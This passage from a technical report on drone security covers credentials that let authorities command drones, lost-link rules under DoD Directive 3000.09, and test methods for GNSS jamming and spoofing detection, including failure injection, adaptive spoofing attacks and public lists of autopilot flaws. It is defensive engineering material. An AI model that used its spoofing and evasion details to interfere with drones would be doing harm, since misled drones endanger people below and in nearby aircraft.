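| Give authorities their own credential | Any command that the credential covers, on every drone that accepts it | The police can still act, but the owner needs a separate way in |

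A complete lockout lets an outsider cut off the owner by triggering the alarm, though it seems the safest response to a stolen key. If the drone instead obeys any valid key, the alarm doesn't restrict someone who has stolen one.

Restricting the drone to safe commands is a better compromise, but which commands are safe depends on the drone's situation. Holding position is unsafe if the drone relies on a false position, and stopping the motors is unsafe over people. For the vaccine drone, the allowed commands could be to hold position using the flow camera, to land at an approved site, and to stop the motors only on the ground. The same key must not be able to lift the restriction, because anyone who stole the key could then lift it.

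Requiring two approvals makes theft much harder but also makes the drone harder to reach. Suppose each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year and each key holder is available 95 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent:

| Keys needed | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that enough key holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 1% | 95% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 90% |
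| Any two of three | 0.03% | 99% |

Requiring any two of three keys is the best choice in this example. It loses its advantage if all the keys are on the same ground station, because a thief who breaks in gets all three. Waiting for a second approval also takes time. If it takes 40 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 600 metres, so an urgent landing should need only one key.

The American rules offer a partial precedent. The official who approves a counter-drone operation is not allowed to also operate the equipment that disrupts the drone. That official signs the plan beforehand, but a trained officer at the scene decides whether to act against each drone. A drone operator could divide the work the same way, with two people approving the route and its limits before take-off and either able to order a landing.

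As with Galileo's broadcasts, a credential for the authorities should not rely on a secret that every drone shares. A digital signature avoids this:

1. The authority keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key.
2. The manufacturer stores the public key in the drone, where it can check signatures but not create them.
3. The authority signs a short-lived permit for a particular police unit, limited to a few commands such as holding or landing.
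4. The drone checks the permit and the unit's signature on the order, carries out the order and tells the operator.

The permit's expiry limits the damage if someone steals the unit's key, provided the drone's clock is right. Limiting a permit to one area likewise works only if the drone knows where it is. It would be far worse if someone stole the authority's own key, because the thief could issue permits for every drone.

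Such a credential would help only with cooperative drones. Someone who builds a drone to attack a stadium would leave it out, so police would still need jammers, which could block the credential's signal. The benefit is a gentler way to stop a lawful drone whose operator does not answer. That seems too small to justify a key that works on every drone, unless the key permits very few commands and the authorities can show that they protect it well.

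For the vaccine drone, it would be reasonable to let the operator order a hold or an approved landing at any time with their own key, and to require a second key on a separate device to set a new route or lift the restrictions. The owner then loses some flexibility during an alarm but never all control.

### The uninterruptible autopilot

In 2006 Boeing received a patent for a similar lockout for airliners. During a hijacking, the autopilot would take control, prevent anyone on board from regaining it, and land the aircraft at a designated airstrip. The pilots, onboard sensors or a government agency using a radio or satellite link could activate the system.

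The system was meant to make threats against the crew useless, since the pilots could not hand over control even if they wanted to. But the pilots would also be unable to correct a false activation or take back control from anyone who broke into the remote link. Safety concerns, including the risk of hacking, have kept the system out of service, and there is no public evidence that any airliner carries it.

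A drone has no crew for a hijacker to threaten, so the main reason for an irreversible lockout is weaker. A lockout triggered by mistake could still send the drone to the wrong place, particularly if the automatic landing relied on spoofed satellite signals. The precedent supports letting an alarm limit the operator's choices more than it supports making the drone's response irreversible.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

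The US military's policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in the version of 25 January 2023. It applies to weapon systems, including armed drones, but not to unarmed drones, such as those used for delivery or surveillance.

**Unauthorised control.** The directive requires safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity that match the possible consequences of outside interference with the weapon. Testing has to include realistic countermeasures by an opponent who adapts, and monitoring continues after the weapon enters service. The directive does not prescribe what a weapon should do once an outsider has taken control. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, points out that the 2023 version adds a requirement for technology that staff can understand and audit. Audit records would help investigators tell a takeover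 from a fault.

Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must end it or get further input from the operator. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can only end the engagement. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, but it has no separate rule for a lost link.

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense explicitly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not choose new targets when it lost communications. The 2023 version drops that explicit requirement but still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would therefore count as autonomous, and would normally need senior approval before development and again before use.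 Some defensive weapons are exempt from that approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off. It also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The directive does not say that deactivation must work without a radio link. A switch on the ground station cannot stop a jammed drone, so a designer who wants to guarantee a stop has to build time and area limits into the drone.

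### Whether to continue under jamming

If every drone landed when it lost its link, one jammer could close a delivery route or stop an attack. Landing early can also be more dangerous than flying on, for example if the drone is over a town and an approved landing site on a clinic roof is two minutes away. Supporters of military autonomy add that humans can keep control of a weapon without constant contact with it. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that the important human judgment is the decision to authorise force, made before a weapon is deployed. It predicts that unreliable communications in a Pacific war will make autonomous weapons increasingly critical.

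The case against is that an earlier decision can become wrong while nobody can reverse it. A bus may stop beside the target, or a patient on a stretcher may be lying on the landing spot. If such changes happen at random, once every T hours on average, the chance of at least one during t hours without contact is

1 − e^(−t/T)

With T at 10 hours, this is 0.8 per cent for a five-minute outage and 18 per cent for a two-hour one. A long flight to a military target therefore carries a much greater risk of acting on outdated information than the last few minutes of a delivery. A mistake with a weapon can also kill people. Better navigation does not reduce this risk of acting on outdated information, because a drone can locate itself exactly and still have outdated orders.

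Jamming can also make the drone's position unreliable, as it did for the armed Ukrainian drones that strayed into Finland. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites the directive's list of causes of failure, which includes jamming and spoofing, as recognition of the risks of autonomous weapons. The list supports concern about these weapons, but the same causes can make a remotely piloted drone fail.

If police are lawfully jamming drones to protect a stadium, a drone that keeps flying towards it defeats the purpose and may lead them to use force. The drone cannot tell who is jamming it, but the operator can plan a response that suits both lawful and hostile jamming. Near a protected site, the drone could turn away and land at an approved spot, provided it has a position source that the jamming does not affect.

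Continuing is easiest to justify when the flight is short, crosses open country, and ends at a place the drone can inspect before landing. The vaccine drone could fly on for a few minutes with a trusted position, use its camera to check that the roof is clear, and divert to another approved site if it isn't. For an armed drone, permission to keep flying should be separate from permission to use force. Permission to use force should expire after a set time without contact, even if the drone still has enough fuel and an accurate position.

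## Testing detection and response before relying on them

A drone that keeps flying while jammed relies on its detector, backup navigation and failsafes working together, perhaps for the first time. An operator can find many of the faults in these systems beforehand by testing in stages. The later stages cost more but include more of the real drone.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out |
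|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded flights | How often the detector gives a false alarm on real sensor data | How the drone reacts, and how that changes the readings |
| Software simulation | How the detector, navigation filter and failsafes affect one another over thousands of flights | Real sensor noise, radio signals and processor timing |
| Simulation with the real autopilot hardware | Whether the software keeps up on the drone's own processor | Real radio signals, vibration and wind |
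| Shielded room | How the real receiver responds to false or jammed signals | A full-length flight; reflections from buildings |
| Licensed outdoor flights | How the whole drone behaves under real interference | Rare conditions; attacks that nobody planned for the test |

The early stages are easy enough to repeat after every software update. Replay tests need recordings that weren't used to tune the detector, for the same reason that a learned detector needs to be tested on whole flights held out of its training data. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) set its alarm limits with data from Stanford University, then tested them on interference recorded in Norway with the same type of receiver and antenna.

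### From simulation to real flight

A simulator's settings can differ from the drone's. According to PX4's *Simulate Failsafes*, the software simulation switches some failsafes off by default, and the simulated battery normally never falls below half. If a tester doesn't load the drone's own settings, the results may not apply to that drone. Simulation with the real autopilot hardware uses the hardware's normal settings.

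The best evidence on how well simulated results carry over comes from Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. They tested a search-and-rescue drone system built on PX4. Their program, SaFUZZ, ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, varying the timing of the pilot's commands, wind, GPS noise and other conditions, and compared each result with the behaviour the team expected.

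The 77 failed runs involved 11 kinds of failure. Eight were real faults and three were mistakes in the test's rules. The system's developers had found only one of the eight in 18 months of ordinary testing, which included hundreds of real flights.

The team then tried to reproduce six of the faults on a real drone. Four recurred, and in one the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two involved geofences, and the real drone responded correctly where the simulated one had not. Real geofences also often triggered earlier than expected. These results come from only one drone system, but they suggest that simulation is good at finding faults and that an operator should check geofences in real flight. The team could not reproduce a fault caused by GPS noise because it could not control the satellite signals outdoors.

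### Why live satellite signals need permission

The simplest way to test a receiver with false signals is to feed them in by cable. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes doing this inside an enclosure lined with conductive mesh, which kept the real signals out. A cable gives precise control but bypasses the antenna, so it cannot test a check on the direction the signals come from. *Xona Pulsar Compatibility with GNSS* (2025) describes adding tests in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, because cable tests may miss the effects of signals travelling through the air.

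Jamming and spoofing signals transmitted outdoors travel beyond the test site. If a jammer's signal is a million times as strong as a satellite's at 100 metres, it is still 100 times as strong at 10 kilometres with a clear line of sight. That is slightly more than the noise of a typical receiver, so every receiver within that distance and line of sight would lose more than half its signal-to-noise ratio, including those in aircraft and ambulances. A spoofing test could give them a false position. The law therefore forbids such transmissions without government permission, and *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes the resulting lack of field data as a significant obstacle to research.

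Jammertest, the Norwegian trial where Hexagon tested its receiver, is the main exception. Public authorities help run it every year on the island of Andøya, and participants may publish their results. According to *Low-Complexity Direct Geolocation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers from Low Earth Orbit* (2026), its great advantage is that the organisers know the position, power and waveform of every transmitter. Most real incidents are illegal or military and leave no such reliable record, and testers cannot measure detection delay without knowing when the interference began.

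An operator without a permit to transmit false signals can still fly the drone over empty ground and use software to add a false position after the receiver. This method needs no such transmission and tests every part of the system except the receiver and its antenna. A safety pilot needs to be able to stop the test without relying on the position estimate.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
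|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of interference to the alarm, with the slowest cases shown | Giving an average that leaves out the attacks the detector missed |
| Missed attacks | Share of attacked flights with no alarm before a deadline | Counting an alarm that came too late to help |
| False alarms per flight hour | Separate alarms in clean flights, divided by the hours flown | Giving a rate per window instead |
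| Greatest departure from the safe area | Furthest distance outside the boundary, measured from the ground | Using the drone's own position log |
| Outcome for people below | Where and how fast the drone came down, and who could have been there | Counting a smooth landing in a crowd as a success |

The deadline for an alarm should be based on how much time the drone has left. In the earlier power-line example, the drone had 20 seconds before it could hit the line, so an alarm after 25 seconds counts as a miss.

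False alarm rates need a common unit, such as alarms per hour, because detectors use windows of different lengths. Park and Yoo chose a rate of one false alarm in 512 windows for drone groups, which is 0.7 an hour with their ten-second windows but would be 7 an hour with one-second windows.

A spoofed drone can leave the geofence while its log shows it inside for the whole flight, so the tester has to track it with radar, cameras or a laser instrument on the ground. To estimate the outcome for people without endangering anyone, the tester can fly over empty land and plot the landing points on a map of the real route. These last two measures matter most, because a drone that raises the alarm within two seconds and then flies "home" to false coordinates would score perfectly on the first three.

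### How many flights are enough

Suppose a detector misses none of the attacks in 30 test flights. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of that result would be

(1 − p)³⁰

If a detector misses no attacks in 30 independent test flights, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With a miss rate of p, the chance of no misses in 30 flights is (1 − p)^30, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.095. Dividing 3 by the number of flights gives a quick approximation, which here is 10 per cent.

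False alarms work the same way, with hours in place of flights. If a detector gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours on average, the chance of none in T hours is

e^(−T/1,000)

This falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 hours. Ten drones flying six hours a day would need 50 days.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Needed with no failures | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% of attacks | 29 flights | 46 flights |
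| Misses fewer than 1% of attacks | 299 flights | 473 flights |
| Fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4,700 hours |

The tester has to choose the number of flights beforehand. Continuing until the results look good makes the detector seem better than it is.

Published tests are often much smaller. The Stanford team shows 24 hours of normal data for one of its detector's measures. Even with no false alarms, that would only support a false-alarm rate below one every eight hours. In Park and Yoo's simulation, a monitor of the navigation filter gave a false alarm in one of ten clean flights, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent.

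The arithmetic also assumes that the test flights are a fair sample of later ones. Three thousand hours over the same field in summer are weak evidence about flights over a city in winter, and replaying one recording a hundred times adds no hours to the sample. Recordings of ordinary deliveries are the easiest source of flight hours without interference. Simulated hours are a poor substitute because simulated noise may be much milder than real noise.

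### Informed attackers, honest faults and several failures at once

A detector's score against a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who has studied it. For example, one defence against the patterned umbrellas missed almost every pattern that the researchers had redesigned to evade it. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* argues that nobody can collect a representative set of gradual spoofing attacks in advance, because the spoofers adapt to the defence. In Park and Yoo's simulations, an attacker who varied the speed of the drift made detection take 5.7 times as long.

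A better test is to give a separate team the detector's code and settings and have it search for attacks in simulation. The operator then reports the result for the worst attack found and how many attempts the team had. If the designers change the detector in response, the team has to start the search again.

The test should also include faults and difficult conditions that no attacker caused, such as compass errors, loose antenna cables, receiver restarts and flights between tall buildings. If it contains only attacks and clean flights, a detector that reports spoofing whenever anything looks unusual will get a perfect score. Some faults are indistinguishable from an attack. Park and Yoo point out that if all of a group's position references share the same error, the readings look just as they would if the satellite positions had shifted. In such cases, the drone should pass if it stays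 safe, whichever cause it reports.

Real emergencies often combine failures, such as a jammed command link and a false position, or a failing battery during a return flight. Ten single faults make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Testing each combination in five phases of flight takes 825 runs, which is impractical outdoors but would take about 18 hours in simulation at the speed Chambers and colleagues achieved. The runs should also cover the moment each fault ends, because the drones in the *Tractor Beam* study were vulnerable when GPS came back.

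### PX4's failsafe simulator and failure injection

PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* is a web page for quickly checking what the autopilot would decide. It runs the same failsafe code as the drone. The user enters the drone's settings, the vehicle type and what has gone wrong, and the page shows the resulting action. Delayed actions take as long as they would in flight, and the user can see what happens if the operator switches modes during the delay. The page follows the latest version of PX4, so an operator with older software should run a local copy of the matching version.

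The simulator shows the decision but not the flight that follows, so it might correctly show "return" without revealing that the drone would return to the wrong place. The user also has to mark the position as invalid, which PX4 itself would not do during a successful spoofing attack.

Failure injection makes a sensor or motor appear to fail while the rest of the system keeps running. PX4's *System Failure Injection* says it works in simulation and on real hardware, if the installed software includes the required module. The tester switches it on, names a component and chooses a fault.

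| Component | Faults available on real hardware |
|---|---|
| Gyroscope, accelerometer | No data, frozen reading, constant error, added noise, growing error |
| Compass, barometer, rangefinder | No data, frozen reading |
| Satellite receiver | No data, frozen reading, false report of fix quality or jamming |
| Optical flow | None |

The constant, noisy and growing errors are in the development version for PX4 2.0. None of the satellite faults makes the position drift, which is the main gap for spoofing tests. The "wrong" setting changes the reported quality of the fix or the jamming status, but not the position. PX4's older guide to simulating failsafes instead describes this setting as an offset of about 111 kilometres, which doesn't resemble a gradual attack either. Park and Yoo's simulations used a setting in ArduPilot's simulator that shifts the GPS position before it reaches the navigation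 filter.

Optical flow is also missing, although many of the responses described earlier depend on it. A tester can cover the camera or fly over featureless ground instead. PX4 may also accept a command for a fault that the simulator cannot produce, so the tester has to confirm in the log that the fault occurred before concluding that the drone survived it.

PX4 leaves failure injection off by default. An operator who turns it on for testing should turn it off afterward, because anyone who can send commands to the drone could use it to stop a motor.

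### An automated search for logic flaws

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right scenario. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (October 2026), Liang, Li and colleagues automated that step with a system of AI agents called Impossible Mission Finder. It looks for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, cases where the software does the wrong thing without crashing.

1. Conventional analysis software traces how each MAVLink command affects the rest of the autopilot's code.
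2. A language model reads the relevant pieces of code and proposes possible flaws.
3. A second agent writes a test for each proposal and runs it in a simulator.
4. A third agent reads the flight log and judges whether the predicted behaviour occurred.

The first step matters because the models did poorly with too much code. In a trial with one known flaw, GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts when it had only the relevant code, and in none when it had the complete files.

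The system proposed 428 flaws. It set aside 235 because testing them required particular hardware, such as a camera mount or winch, and tested the other 193. It rejected 46 of those and reported 147. Two experts then checked the reports by hand, threw out 40 and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105 previously unknown flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Poor handling of values in a command | 57 |
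| Autopilot modules working from inconsistent information | 29 |
| Departure from the MAVLink specification | 11 |
| Safeguard not applied properly | 8 |

Some of the flaws affect pausing, geofences and returning home, which a drone may need when it detects interference. The flaws were checked by hand, so the count is credible for simulation. It is unclear how many would appear on a real aircraft, since two of the six faults that Chambers and colleagues tested in flight did not. The search also misses flaws. In a separate test, the log-reading agent recognised only 19 of 25 confirmed flaws, so some of the 46 rejected proposals may have been real. The search did not cover satellite spoofing.

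Liang and colleagues do not report any response from the PX4 or ArduPilot developers, so it is unclear how many of the flaws the developers have confirmed or fixed. The full list is public, which helps attackers as well as operators. Anyone who flies either autopilot should check whether their version has any of the listed flaws and repeat their failsafe tests after each update.

### A search for weaknesses in drone groups

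A group of drones can have weaknesses that no single drone has. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, June 2026) looks for cases where a false position on one drone makes a different drone crash. This can happen because each drone steers partly by the positions its neighbours report. The drone that crashes has accurate sensors, so its own spoofing detector has no false readings to detect.

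The first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, estimates which drones influence the others most, then adjusts the timing of the false position to bring another drone closer to an obstacle. The second, SwarmFuzzBinary, compares a flight without interference to one with the longest interference. If another drone passes the obstacle on opposite sides in the two flights, some duration in between may cause a collision, and the tool searches for it by repeatedly halving the range of durations.

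The team tested two published methods of controlling a group of drones, using groups of 5, 10 or 15 and false offsets of 5 or 10 metres. Each tool searched 600 simulated missions per method.

| Control method | Missions with a weakness, SwarmFuzzGraph | Missions with a weakness, SwarmFuzzBinary | Average weaknesses per mission, SwarmFuzzBinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 48.8% | 60.2% | 5 |
| Olfati-Saber | 0% | 86.5% | 7 |

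The bottom row shows that a clean test result can be misleading, because anyone who had used only the first tool would have concluded that the Olfati-Saber method was safe. Random testing is also a weak substitute for a directed search. With five drones and a 10-metre offset, random testing found weaknesses in 8 per cent of Vicsek missions, while SwarmFuzzGraph's directed search found them in 49 per cent.

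These rates apply to simulated groups that avoid collisions using GPS alone, in still air and with a constant false offset. Drones that also measure the distance to obstacles directly might avoid many of the crashes. Yao and colleagues recommend comparing GPS with other sensors and allowing for sensor errors when tuning a group's controls. They do not report a response from the developers of either method, and they have not tested the attacks on real drones.
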